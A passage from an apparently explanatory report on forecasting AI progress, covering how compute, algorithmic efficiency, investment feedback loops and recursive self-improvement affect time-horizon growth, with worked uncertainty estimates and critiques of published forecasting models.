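E is the compute that a laboratory uses for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. If A^β grows faster than E^λ, the fraction shrinks and progress slows. If it grows more slowly, progress speeds up. The growth rate of A therefore settles where the two grow equally fast:

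**growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E**

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that A gets halfway to this rate within months while compute grows as fast as it has. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a laboratory's R&D compute, C and E both grow at the rate of the total. Substituting this into the equation for the time horizon gives

**growth of Y = elasticity × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute**

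From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's R&D compute and the time horizon of its models both grew at roughly constant rates. If the equation is right, the elasticity must also have been constant, which is possible only if F is a power law. Whitfill and colleagues assume this power law will continue to hold, so slower compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth in proportion. The two historical growth rates were nearly equal, so their ratio was close to 1. An elasticity of 0.454 and a separate estimate of 0.95 for λ/β predict a ratio of 0.89, which is reasonably close.

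Whitfill and colleagues tested whether the elasticity is constant using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A is the same for every model in a family, so if the elasticity is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. METR measured the horizons of the Llama models directly, though less carefully than usual, and the team estimated the others from benchmark scores. A fit with a shared slope had an R² of 0.906 on 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute.

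The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all the Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, leaving the largest with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the least compute needed to reach the same loss under the Chinchilla law. This raised the R² to 0.949.

This is moderate support for half of the theory, the link from training compute to the time horizon. The 30 points come from only two families, and each model appears several times with scores from different benchmarks, so they aren't 30 independent tests. The test provides no evidence that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, which the forecast depends on just as much.

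The same equations imply that algorithms improved about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x. Tadepalli calculates from this that better software accounted for 46% of the growth in time horizons and more training compute for the rest. The algorithmic rate and the elasticity should come from the same fit, because together they have to reproduce the observed growth. If compute explains less of that growth, algorithms must explain more. Combining Ho and colleagues' 6x with Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity of 0.454 would give faster growth than METR observed from 2019 to 2025.

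### What could change the size of the delay

Whitfill and colleagues forecast that a one-month horizon will arrive four years late at 50% reliability and seven years late at 80%. They assume that computing power per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that compute keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate after OpenAI's spending projection ends.

The delay would be longer if compute has diminishing returns. Even after the data adjustment, the line for the two model families bends slightly, and letting the elasticity fall as compute rises improves the R² to 0.972. This change lengthens the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven, so a slight bend in the line for a few models can affect the forecast more than the details of the spending projection.

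The main model doesn't treat research labour as a separate input, but Whitfill and colleagues add it in an appendix. They give labour two thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and assume that OpenAI's headcount grows 1.6x a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If headcount grows 2.3x a year, the rate Tadepalli cites for OpenAI, the cut is roughly 40%. Adding human labour therefore changes the result little. AI systems that do the research themselves could change it much more, because their number can grow far faster than a company can hire. The next section considers models that include such systems.

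### Testing the relation on 2024–2026

Since 2024, AI capability has grown faster, while growth in chip sales has slowed. METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023 on, according to Tadepalli. In Ho and colleagues' data, frontier capability rose 1.95 times as fast after around April 2024 as before. Epoch AI reports that the ECI frontier has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Over the same period, growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter fell from about 6x a year to 2.5x.

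The proportional model uses a laboratory's own R&D compute as its input. The leading laboratories have been taking a larger share of the world's chips, and OpenAI's total computing power grew about 3.9x in 2024 and 4.5x in 2025. With chip sales as the input, the model would have wrongly predicted that the doubling time of the time horizon would lengthen from seven months to almost fourteen, because growth of 2.5x is about half of 6x in logarithmic terms.

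Using laboratory data removes most of the contradiction but doesn't explain the acceleration. Ho and colleagues note that METR's researchers saw a possible shift in 2024, when the doubling time for time horizons fell from seven months to four. OpenAI's R&D compute and time horizon had been growing at nearly the same rate, so for compute to explain a four-month doubling time, R&D compute would have to grow about 8x a year. OpenAI's total grew about half that fast. Its spending on R&D compute was due to rise only 1.8x in 2025, which would increase computing power about 2.5x if price-performance improved 1.4x.

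A simple delay between chip sales and their effect on capability is unlikely to explain the faster progress in 2024 and 2025. Chips sold during the surge of 2023 had to be installed and used for experiments before they could improve a model. But if that delay explained the faster progress, progress should have slowed again as the weaker growth in chip sales took effect. Instead, by November 2026 the ECI had been rising in a straight line for two years.

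Reasoning training is a better explanation. Every model that set a new capability record in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. In the model's terms, the new training method raised A by more than the growth in experimental compute would predict. However, the estimated break comes about five months before the first reasoning models, so either its date is imprecise or something else had already changed. Epoch AI's comparison of 14 and 6 points is also confounded, because developers put their best methods into reasoning models, and the others may have fallen behind partly because developers neglected them.

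A single invention should produce a jump, followed by a return to the old rate. Two years of steady growth at a faster rate looks more like the result of developers scaling up a method. If C included the fast-growing compute for reasoning training, with the right weight, effective compute might have grown much faster than the usual estimates of training compute suggest. Public data isn't enough to distinguish this from better algorithms, because laboratories don't publish how much compute they use after pretraining. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because growth that came from scaling up a small compute budget has to slow once that budget is about as large as the one for pretraining.

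Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which the equation Y = F(A × C) leaves out. According to *The Price of Progress*, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, would have improved only about half as fast if the cost of running the test had stayed constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference in competition mathematics and software engineering. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so higher spending per task probably explains only part of the faster growth in time horizons. The software result is weak evidence, though, because it is based on only 19 models.

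Laboratories might instead have changed how they divide their R&D compute, which the model assumes stays constant. Suppose a laboratory raised the share for training from 10% to 20% in one year while its R&D compute grew 3.3x. With λ/β at 0.95, the time horizon would grow about 25% faster that year. This is too little to explain a near-doubling of the rate, and a share can't keep doubling for long. The evidence also suggests that the training share fell in 2025, because GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Laboratories may also have changed the kinds of experiments they run, but outsiders have no data on this.

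Some of the acceleration could be measurement error. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time, and the 1.95x they found in the real data was just below their 2x threshold. METR's task suite has few long tasks, so its estimates for the strongest models depend on a small number of tasks. Of the 96 tasks with lengths based on successful human attempts, three quarters take less than 1.3 hours and the longest takes 18.5 hours. A flaw in METR's tasks wouldn't explain why the ECI sped up at about the same time, but the two measures aren't fully independent, because they cover many of the same models and both favour the mathematics and coding that reasoning training improves most.

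The data therefore rule out global chip sales as a stand-in for laboratory compute. They also make it unlikely that a simple delay or a shift toward training runs was the main cause of the acceleration. They do not show how much of it came from better algorithms, unmeasured training compute and higher spending per task.

Forecasters therefore can't treat the ratio between time-horizon growth and compute growth as fixed. If compute growth halved, the time horizon's doubling time would rise from 196 days to 392 under the model fitted to 2019–2025, or from 131 days to 262 under the model fitted to the period since 2023. The choice of period changes the forecast by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 2 for the slowdown itself. It is still unknown whether slower compute growth would slow progress in proportion. Finding out would take a year or more in which a leading laboratory's R&D compute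 clearly grew more slowly.

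## Models in which AI progress changes investment

Whitfill and colleagues take OpenAI's spending plan as given and ask how it will affect capability. But capability also affects spending, because a better AI model brings in more revenue or persuades investors that revenue is coming. Its developer spends the money on chips and research, which lead to a still better model. A forecast that fixes spending in advance omits this feedback, so several researchers have built forecasting models that calculate some of the spending from AI progress.

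### How strong a loop has to be

Each link in the loop has an elasticity. Suppose 1% more capability raises revenue by 1%, 1% more revenue buys 1% more compute, and 1% more compute raises capability by 0.5%. Multiplying the three gives the strength of the loop, r = 0.5. If a lucky discovery then raises capability by 1%, the first trip round the loop adds 0.5%, the second adds 0.25%, and so on. As long as r is below 1, the total effect is the original gain multiplied by

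**1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)**

If each trip around the loop between AI progress and investment adds r times as much as the one before, the total gain is twice the original gain at r = 0.5 and ten times at r = 0.9. At r = 1, every trip adds the same amount, so growth continues without any further outside push. Growth speeds up when r is above 1.

The formula gives the final size of the effect but not how long it takes. If each pass through the loop takes two years and r is 0.5, half of the extra gain arrives within two years and three quarters within four.

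Past growth rates already include the feedback from AI progress to investment. The cost of training runs grew 3.5x a year partly because earlier models impressed customers and investors. A forecaster who extends that trend and then multiplies it by 1/(1 − r) counts the feedback twice.

### Spending after a "wake-up"

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) simulates a world in which AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI. At each step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts it into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. In the best-guess version, a training run of 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms is enough for AI to perform 20% of tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, and 10³⁶ FLOP is enough for all of them. AI then takes over that share of the work in software research,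 chip research and the wider economy, so the next step starts with better algorithms, better chips and a larger economy.

If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − x). AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did. Under Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining human tasks limit output, the multiplier can reach 1/(1 − x)³. Automating a fifth of the tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 1.95, and automating half of them multiplies it by 2 to 8.

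The model calculates these gains, but Davidson chose most of the investment growth himself. Investment grows slowly until AI could automate 6% of tasks, when companies and governments "wake up" to its value. Spending on the largest training run then roughly triples each year until developers can't give the run a larger share of the world's chips. After that, it doubles about every three years. Spending on research also grows faster after the wake-up, rising from about 4% a year to 17% for chips and from 20% to 25% for software.

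The full *Takeoff speeds report* describes these numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The three-year doubling, for example, is based on TSMC's revenue growth, the growth of munitions production in wartime, and the time it takes to build a chip factory. The model calculates only one effect of AI progress on spending, which comes through the size of the economy. If automation raises economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on training also grows four percentage points faster.

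In the best-guess version of Davidson's model, if only human investment drove progress, AI would take about 12 years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Automation cuts this to about five years. When Davidson varied the inputs over 10,000 simulations, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

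Davidson's forecast depends most on how much compute full automation requires, but the feedback makes it less sensitive to that number than Cotra's. Raising the requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP moves the date from 2038 to 2050 in Davidson's model and from 2043 to 2062 in Cotra's. Most of the difference between the two models comes from AI systems speeding up research and growth before they can do everything, which brings the date forward by about six years. The share of world output spent on training also grows faster in Davidson's model, which brings the date forward by about two years.

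### Spending chosen for its future benefits

Davidson acknowledges that his model leaves out people's reasons for investing. *GATE* calculates investment by assuming that a social planner, a single imaginary decision-maker, divides the world's output among consumption, computing, research on chips and algorithms, and ordinary capital such as machinery. The planner tries to give people the most consumption over time, counting later consumption for less. More compute automates more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. The planner can therefore increase spending long before AI earns enough to cover it, if the later benefits justify it.

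The model calculates the paths of investment, compute, automation and output. The user supplies the compute needed for full automation, the returns to research, the limits on hardware, and how easily AI can replace human work. The user also sets adjustment costs, which make each additional unit of compute more expensive the faster supply grows. The speed of the build-out in the first years must depend heavily on these costs, because a planner who foresees large benefits has a strong reason to build quickly.

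Epoch AI used a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about competition among AI companies. An AI company counts its own profit, while the planner also counts the gains to customers and to other companies that learn from the research. In the standard version, the planner also knows in advance how much automation the compute will bring. Both assumptions should push investment above what real companies would choose.

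*GATE* has two optional additions that make it more realistic. One makes the planner undervalue research, and the other replaces perfect foresight with beliefs that change as automation proceeds. But the user has to choose how much the planner undervalues research. *GATE* is therefore better for estimating how much AI investment would be worthwhile than for predicting the capital spending of Microsoft or Google.

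### How much revenue a better model brings in

AI Futures, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has estimated the link from capability to revenue. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, so

**revenue = present revenue × 10^(gain in ECI / 15)**

At the current pace, a gain of 15 points takes about a year.

AI Futures uses this formula to estimate when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, not to calculate investment. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters guess how much revenue the company will have when the Automated Coder arrives. The formula converts that revenue into an ECI score, and the rest of the model estimates when effective compute will be high enough to reach that score. Compute growth comes from a separate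 projection, which the group last updated in December 2025.

The date depends on the guessed revenue and how fast revenue grows. The forecasters expect growth to slow, so they use 5–7x a year instead of the 10x Anthropic has achieved. Two other methods, based on time horizons and on how much AI speeds up programmers, gave similar dates. AI Futures finds this somewhat encouraging, but all three methods use the same compute projection. The forecasters also say they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views.

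The revenue formula is more useful for estimating the strength of the spending loop, r, which also depends on how much compute raises ECI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts this effect at about 6.5 points for each unit of ln(compute), or 15 points for each tenfold increase. Since 15 points also bring ten times the revenue, r is 1 if the developer spends a fixed share of its revenue on compute and prices stay the same. If revenue instead grows 5–7x for every 15 points, r is between 0.70 and 0.85, and the loop multiplies an initial gain by three to six.

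These values of r are probably too high. Revenue also grew because customers were still adopting older models and because developers used more of their chips to serve them. The estimated effect of compute on ECI may also be too high, since larger models tend to be newer and have better algorithms.

Rising chip prices weaken the loop further when the whole industry expands at once. If the elasticity of chip supply is 1, ten times the spending buys only 3.2 times the compute, which halves r. A single developer such as Anthropic can avoid this for a while by buying chips that would otherwise go to others, so the loop can be much stronger for it than for the industry.

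### Whether AI research already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues are mainly interested in a loop that needs no additional money. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute if

**return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1**

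The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both in logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each tripled every year, which makes the return 1. They assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as the equivalent increase in compute, so the last term is the same 6.5 ECI points. The middle term must then be at least 1/6.5, so each ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

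The best available estimate is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, compounded, which comes from comparing two models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain, so they conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, although it appears to be getting stronger.

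A loop below the threshold can still add a lot to growth. At 9% a point, r is just under 0.6, so the loop more than doubles the growth that comes from outside it. If AI only doubles productivity, which is one AI Futures forecaster's median estimate for coding, r is about 0.3 and the loop multiplies that growth by 1.4.

The conclusion also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table shows the threshold for other rates of algorithmic progress, with research effort still growing 3x a year. The 6x rate is the frontier estimate by Ho and colleagues, and 10x is the highest rate that Cunningham and colleagues list.

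| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6x | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% |

The staff's estimate of 6x is already about at the threshold. But that estimate is probably too high, and it covers only engineering, which is one part of research. Research effort may also have grown faster than 3x recently. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort lowers the return to research and raises the threshold. "Not yet" is therefore a reasonable but uncertain reading of the evidence.

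The effect of capability on research may keep rising. AI Futures extrapolates "uplift minus one", the proportion by which AI increases programmers' speed. If this doubles every five months while the ECI gains 15 points a year, each point will eventually add about 12% to coding speed. If it doubles every 3.5 months, the rate AI Futures derives from Anthropic's surveys, each point will eventually add about 17%, slightly above the 15% threshold. Research as a whole would speed up less, because experiments also need compute.

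Some evidence also suggests the loop could weaken. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. If agents use up the easy improvements and can't find the hard ones, the loop would produce a burst of progress and then slow down.

Cunningham and colleagues' calibration leaves out revenue and investment, which they expect to work more slowly. Their full condition adds the strengths of the loops together, but they leave that calculation to future work. On the figures above, the research loop comes to about 0.3–0.6, and a revenue loop weakened by chip prices might add 0.5, for a total of 0.8–1.1 before counting the additional experiments that the revenue would pay for. These inputs are too rough to show that the threshold for self-sustaining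 growth is near, but they do show that estimating the research loop alone isn't enough to tell whether growth sustains itself.

The two loops can also run at different speeds. AI might become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without becoming much more useful to paying customers. Algorithms would then improve quickly while revenue, and the compute it pays for, grew more slowly.

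### When chip research depends on chip spending

In Davidson's model and *GATE*, computing power per dollar depends on how much companies spend on chip research, whereas earlier forecasts such as Cotra's assume it improves independently of that spending. *GATE* uses the same equation that Whitfill and colleagues use for algorithms, with computing power per dollar in place of algorithmic efficiency and spending on chip research in place of experimental compute. Under this equation, progress slows if chips keep getting harder to improve and research spending stays flat.

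Davidson estimated the strength of this effect from data on semiconductor research and graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Each time cumulative spending on chip research doubled, computing power per dollar doubled about 5.2 times. The table applies this estimate to a case where computing power per dollar has been growing 1.4x a year.

| Annual spending on chip research | Price-performance after 5 years | After 10 years |
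|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 5.4x | 29x |
| Stays flat | 4.3x | 13x |
| Falls by half and stays there | 2.2x | 4.3x |

Flat research spending reduces the improvement by only about a fifth over five years but by more than half over ten. Wright's law gave a much sharper slowdown when chip production stopped growing. Cumulative production of AI chips has been growing so fast that its growth rate falls quickly once annual production levels off. Cumulative spending on chip research has built up over decades and grows only about 6% a year, so its growth rate falls more slowly when annual spending is flat.

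Which result is closer to the truth depends on what kind of research improves AI chips. Other customers would keep paying for general advances in manufacturing after AI spending levelled off, so progress would last longer if those advances matter most than if designs made specifically for AI do. Davidson's data cover the whole semiconductor industry, which spent about $70 billion a year on research, compared with perhaps a few billion for AI chips. Returns to research have also fallen. Each doubling of cumulative research brought about seven doublings in price-performance between 1970 and 2008, but only about four between 2008 and 2018.

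For the same reason, a surge in research spending takes a long time to have its full effect. After Davidson's wake-up, annual spending on chip research grows 17% a year, but cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach 10% annual growth. Software can respond faster because a better algorithm improves every chip already in use, whereas a better chip design helps only those who buy new chips.

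### Outside money and construction delays

AI laboratories pay for much of their compute with investors' money, so current revenue doesn't determine what they spend. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing revenue in the loop with the laboratory's whole budget, and asking how much additional funding a more capable model attracts. This would account for a company raising billions after an impressive demonstration, but there are no credible estimates of the elasticity of funding with respect to capability, which may also change suddenly. Investors who expect rapid progress can make the loop stronger than sales would justify, and if they lose confidence, spending can fall while the models are still improving.

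Outside money also makes revenue harder to interpret. A reader commenting on the AI Futures forecast argued that much AI revenue in 2026 comes from pilot projects and supplier-financed computing deals. Such revenue can grow without a matching gain in capability. Another reader pointed out that if several laboratories have equally good models, competition could push revenue down while capability rises. AI Futures agrees that revenue depends on more than capability, and uses its judgement to try to allow for this when choosing a growth rate.

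Improvements in AI capability have so far had little visible effect on the output of the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Such small effects are a problem for using Davidson's model or *GATE* to forecast the next few years, because both rely on a growing economy to fund more AI. However, AI companies' revenue can grow much faster than the economy for a while, since customers can move money from other purchases.

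Another weakness of Davidson's model is that it assumes people put AI to work as soon as it is good enough. He expects delays to be short in AI research and chip production, where companies face fewer regulations and don't have to win over the public, but he still lengthened his estimate of the transition by about 30% to allow for delays and other frictions. AI Futures has since added training time to its forecast, because many improvements to algorithms have no effect until a developer trains a new model with them. This slowed the later stages of the forecast.

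Building data centres takes longer than training a model, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. In a two-year forecast, the revenue loop has time to run about once, so money from a better model adds at most r times the original gain. The software research loop can run several times in the same period, so its strength matters more for a short forecast. The revenue loop matters more after 2028, when today's sales and funding will have paid for data centres that companies haven't yet begun to build.

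## Combining the estimates and their uncertainty

A complete forecast needs a growth rate for each input, a judgement of how wrong each rate might be, and an assumption about how the inputs affect one another. The illustrative example below forecasts the effective compute of the largest training run over the four years from late 2026, using rounded numbers close to the estimates in earlier sections. It doesn't model feedback loops separately, because the past growth rates it is based on already include their effects.

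### A worked forecast

The yearly rates in the table are natural logarithms of growth factors, so adding the rates is equivalent to multiplying the factors. The last column shows how much the four-year result changes if an input's rate is one standard deviation higher every year.

| Input | Log growth per year | Growth factor | Standard deviation | Share of variance | Effect after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
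| Spending | 0.5 | 1.65x | 0.2 | 18% | 2.2x |
| Price-performance | 0.4 | 1.49x | 0.1 | 4.5% | 1.5x |
| Share of chips and run length | 0.1 | 1.1x | 0.1 | 4.5% | 1.5x |
| Algorithms | 1.1 | 3x | 0.4 | 73% | 5x |
| Total | 2.1 | 8.2x | 0.47 | 100% | 6.5x |

Capex at the five biggest spenders has grown 70% a year since the release of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*. That is 0.53 in natural logarithms, and the example uses 0.5 to allow for a slight slowdown. The price-performance rate comes from Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, which gives a 90% interval of 36–66% a year. That interval implies a standard deviation of 0.06, but the example uses 0.1 because the interval describes 2023–2025 and the rate may change. Multiplying the two growth factors gives 2.5x a year, which matches the recent growth in the computing power of chips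 sold.

For algorithms, a standard deviation of 0.4 gives an 80% range of 1.8x to 5x a year. Epoch AI found almost the same spread, 1.8x to 5.3x, among existing estimates in 2025. The frontier estimate of 6x a year is above both ranges, so a forecaster who trusts it should use a higher central rate.

Log growth of 2.1 a year adds up to 8.4 over four years, which multiplies effective compute by about 4,400. If the four errors are independent, their variances add to 0.22, giving a standard deviation of 0.47. If the combined error persists for all four years, the standard deviation grows to 4 × 0.47 = 1.88. An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, or a factor of about 11, so the range for growth in effective compute is 400x to 49,000x.

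Drawing a new, independent error every year would shrink that factor to 3.3, because good and bad years would partly cancel. Persistent errors are the safer assumption here. Most of the uncertainty is about measurement, and someone who has overestimated algorithmic progress will overestimate it every year. (Farmer and Lafond's formula for technology costs includes both kinds of error.)

The range looks smaller when expressed as dates. At the two ends of the 80% range for the growth rate, the 4,400-fold gain takes 3.1 or 5.6 years instead of four. A slow rate adds more time than an equally unlikely fast rate saves, because the time needed is the gain divided by the growth rate.

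The 0.1 for share and run length is the most debatable number in the table. It makes training compute grow 2.7x a year, whereas the largest runs have grown 5x a year since 2020. Reproducing 5x would require 0.7, which is six standard deviations higher. The example assumes that runs are close to their maximum useful length and that leading laboratories can't keep raising their share of the world's chips as quickly as before. If training compute instead keeps growing 5x a year until late 2030, the central result will be 11 times too low. The standard deviations in the table don't cover that possibility, so the 80% range is conditional on the slowdown.

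Multiplying the log growth in effective compute by an elasticity gives the growth in capability. With Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity of 0.454, the natural log of the time horizon rises by 0.95 a year, so the horizon doubles every 8.7 months and is 45 times as long after four years. Uncertainty in effective compute gives an 80% range of about 15x to 135x for the four-year increase. With the elasticity of 0.62 from Ho and colleagues' capability score, the central estimate would be 180x, outside that range. A forecaster who samples all four inputs but applies a single elasticity therefore leaves out one of the largest uncertainties.

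### Which errors matter

The standard deviation for algorithms is twice that for spending, so algorithms contribute four times as much variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Knowing the future rate of price-performance exactly would shrink the four-year range only from a factor of 11 to 10.5, while knowing the rate of algorithmic progress exactly would shrink it to 3.5. This is a reason to spend less time refining the chip-price series and more time measuring algorithms, at least for a forecast of effective compute. A forecast of training compute alone doesn't include algorithms, and spending accounts for two thirds of its variance.

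Errors in different inputs can also be correlated. For each pair of inputs with correlation ρ, the variance of the total changes by

**2 × ρ × σ₁ × σ₂**

where σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. Over a few years, heavy spending tends to raise chip prices, so spending and price-performance probably have a negative correlation. If it is −0.7, the variance falls by 0.028, from 0.22 to 0.192, and the standard deviation only from 0.47 to 0.44. The same correlation matters much more in a forecast of training compute, where it cuts the four-year range from a factor of 3.5 to 2.5.

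A positive correlation between spending and algorithmic progress would have a larger effect. Epoch AI observes that algorithmic progress and hardware investment seem to have grown together, which makes sense if researchers need compute for experiments and better models attract money. A correlation of 0.5 raises the standard deviation to 0.55 and widens the range to a factor of 17. Including only the negative correlation, which is better known, would make the forecast look more certain than it is.

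### If spending stops growing

Correlations describe how errors move together, but they don't show what would happen if one input changed abruptly. If spending stays flat from the start and algorithmic progress is unaffected, total growth falls from 2.1 to 1.6, and the same gain takes 1.3 times as long.

If algorithmic progress is instead proportional to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the delay is much longer. Compute growth halves from 1.0 to 0.5, so algorithmic growth also halves, from 1.1 to 0.55. The total falls from 2.1 to 1.05, and the gain takes twice as long. Counting research labour separately, as in their appendix, reduces this to about 1.8 times as long. The table shows the time needed for the 4,400-fold gain at three rates of price-performance.

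| Assumption | 1.35x a year | 1.49x a year | 1.65x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 4.2 years | 4.0 years | 3.8 years |
| Spending is flat, algorithms unaffected | 5.6 years | 5.3 years | 4.9 years |
| Spending is flat, algorithms follow compute | 10.0 years | 8.0 years | 6.7 years |

If algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, moving price-performance by one standard deviation changes the date by about four months. Assuming that algorithms follow compute changes it by almost three years. The price trend matters much only in the bottom row, where each improvement in chips also speeds up algorithms. A forecaster should therefore decide how algorithmic progress depends on compute before choosing between 40% and 49% annual growth in price-performance.

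In 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* similarly pushed back its median date for full coding automation by three to five years, mainly because it changed how it models the automation of AI research. It reports that this change affected the forecast more than the new data did.

We can't yet use the data to choose between the bottom two rows. Publishing both dates is more useful than averaging them, because a reader with a view on the interaction can pick the relevant one.

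### How published models treat uncertainty

Cotra's 2020 forecast put a distribution on the compute needed for training but used single values for how fast computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn objected to these "static point estimates" and wanted distributions that change over time. In his best-guess version, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1.3–1.6 years instead of every 2–3.5. Together with his changes to the anchors, this moves the median date from about 2052 to 2036. But he didn't rebuild the model to sample the growth rates. For a separate personal estimate, he adjusted the weights on the anchors to represent uncertainty the model left out, and got a median of 2041. This widens the final range, but he warns that the weights then no longer mean much by themselves.

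Epoch AI's 2023 model samples the growth rates and limits as well as the compute requirement, and its 80% range runs from 2025 to 2084, around a median of 2029. Part of the long tail comes from the limits. The model replaces a projected value v with

**limit × (1 − e^(−v/limit))**

which barely changes a value far below the limit but flattens growth near it. If a simulation draws a high requirement and low limits, it may wait decades for economic growth to supply the rest. Epoch AI cautions that models of this kind, which extrapolate inputs without modelling what drives them, can overstate the chance of very long timelines.

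A detailed specification also makes errors visible. The model's main text gives spending growth of 146–246% a year, while its appendix draws from a distribution centred on 63%. The main text's range may have been intended as growth factors of 1.46x to 2.46x, but the midpoint of that range would still give 15x growth over four years, compared with 7x at the centre of the appendix's distribution.

When two sources disagree, averaging them can hide the disagreement. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated that the compute used in AI grows 6.3x a year based on historical training data, or 3.4x based on Dean's forecast. Over four years, those rates give growth of about 1,600x and 130x. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight, got an average of 4.1x a year, and added random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. The historical rate is more than four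 standard deviations from that average, so their simulations almost never produce it, even though it had a quarter of the weight. Using 3.4x in three quarters of the simulations and 6.3x in the rest would have preserved the disagreement.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the number of large models released in 2020–2023, and all the observed counts fell within their 90% intervals. That is reassuring but weak evidence, because they chose the ranges using data from the same years.

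In 2025, Epoch AI instead used three scenarios to forecast how many notable models will exceed given amounts of training compute. The conservative, median and aggressive scenarios differ in investment, the total number of models and the number close to the largest run. Within each scenario, Epoch AI sampled chip price-performance, run length and how compute is spread across models. The scenarios give 61, 235 and 528 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. Each scenario's 80% interval leaves out uncertainty about investment, so it is much narrower than a full forecast interval. Epoch AI assigned no probabilities to the scenarios, and it says the conservative scenario's combination of low investment and unusually high concentration isn't necessarily likely.

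Scenarios are easier to discuss than a single wide distribution because a reader can check whether investment is following the low path or the high one, but they are less useful to someone who needs the probability of an outcome.

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a forecast changes when an input changes. Epoch AI moved one input at a time from its lowest value to its highest. In the early years of the forecast, the count of models above 10²⁶ FLOP depended heavily on how many models were close in size to the largest run. By 2030 this hardly mattered, because 10²⁶ FLOP would be an ordinary size. Price-performance and run length had little effect throughout. That result applies to counting models above a fixed threshold, not to forecasting the largest run.

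A sensitivity analysis can also miss uncertainty in whatever the modeller held fixed. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. The predicted date depends most on how quickly software gets harder to improve and how much extra capability it takes to automate more research. But the model uses a single path for compute, with growth of 2.6x a year until 2029, so the sensitivity analysis doesn't test alternatives. Changing one input at a time also misses the effect of combinations. In METR's model, the date moves past 2036 only if automation is slow and returns diminish steeply.

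More parameters don't necessarily make a forecast more reliable. METR points out that one parameter in the AI Futures model, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the predicted arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The median date from a model this sensitive is hard to interpret without the value of that parameter.

One of the AI Futures forecasters moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown flaws in the simulation and possible data shortages. The adjustment is subjective, but he published both sets of figures, so readers can undo it.

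### Checking someone else's forecast

- Are spending and prices both in real dollars or both in nominal dollars? The worked forecast combines Epoch AI's inflation-adjusted 49% (45% without the adjustment) with capex from company filings, which don't adjust for inflation, and so overstates compute by about 11% after four years.

- Does any gain appear twice? Dean's 3.4x already includes 1.5x a year from a rising share of chips in use, so multiplying it by another factor for the same share would count that growth again. Smaller number formats can likewise end up in both the price-performance and the algorithmic terms.

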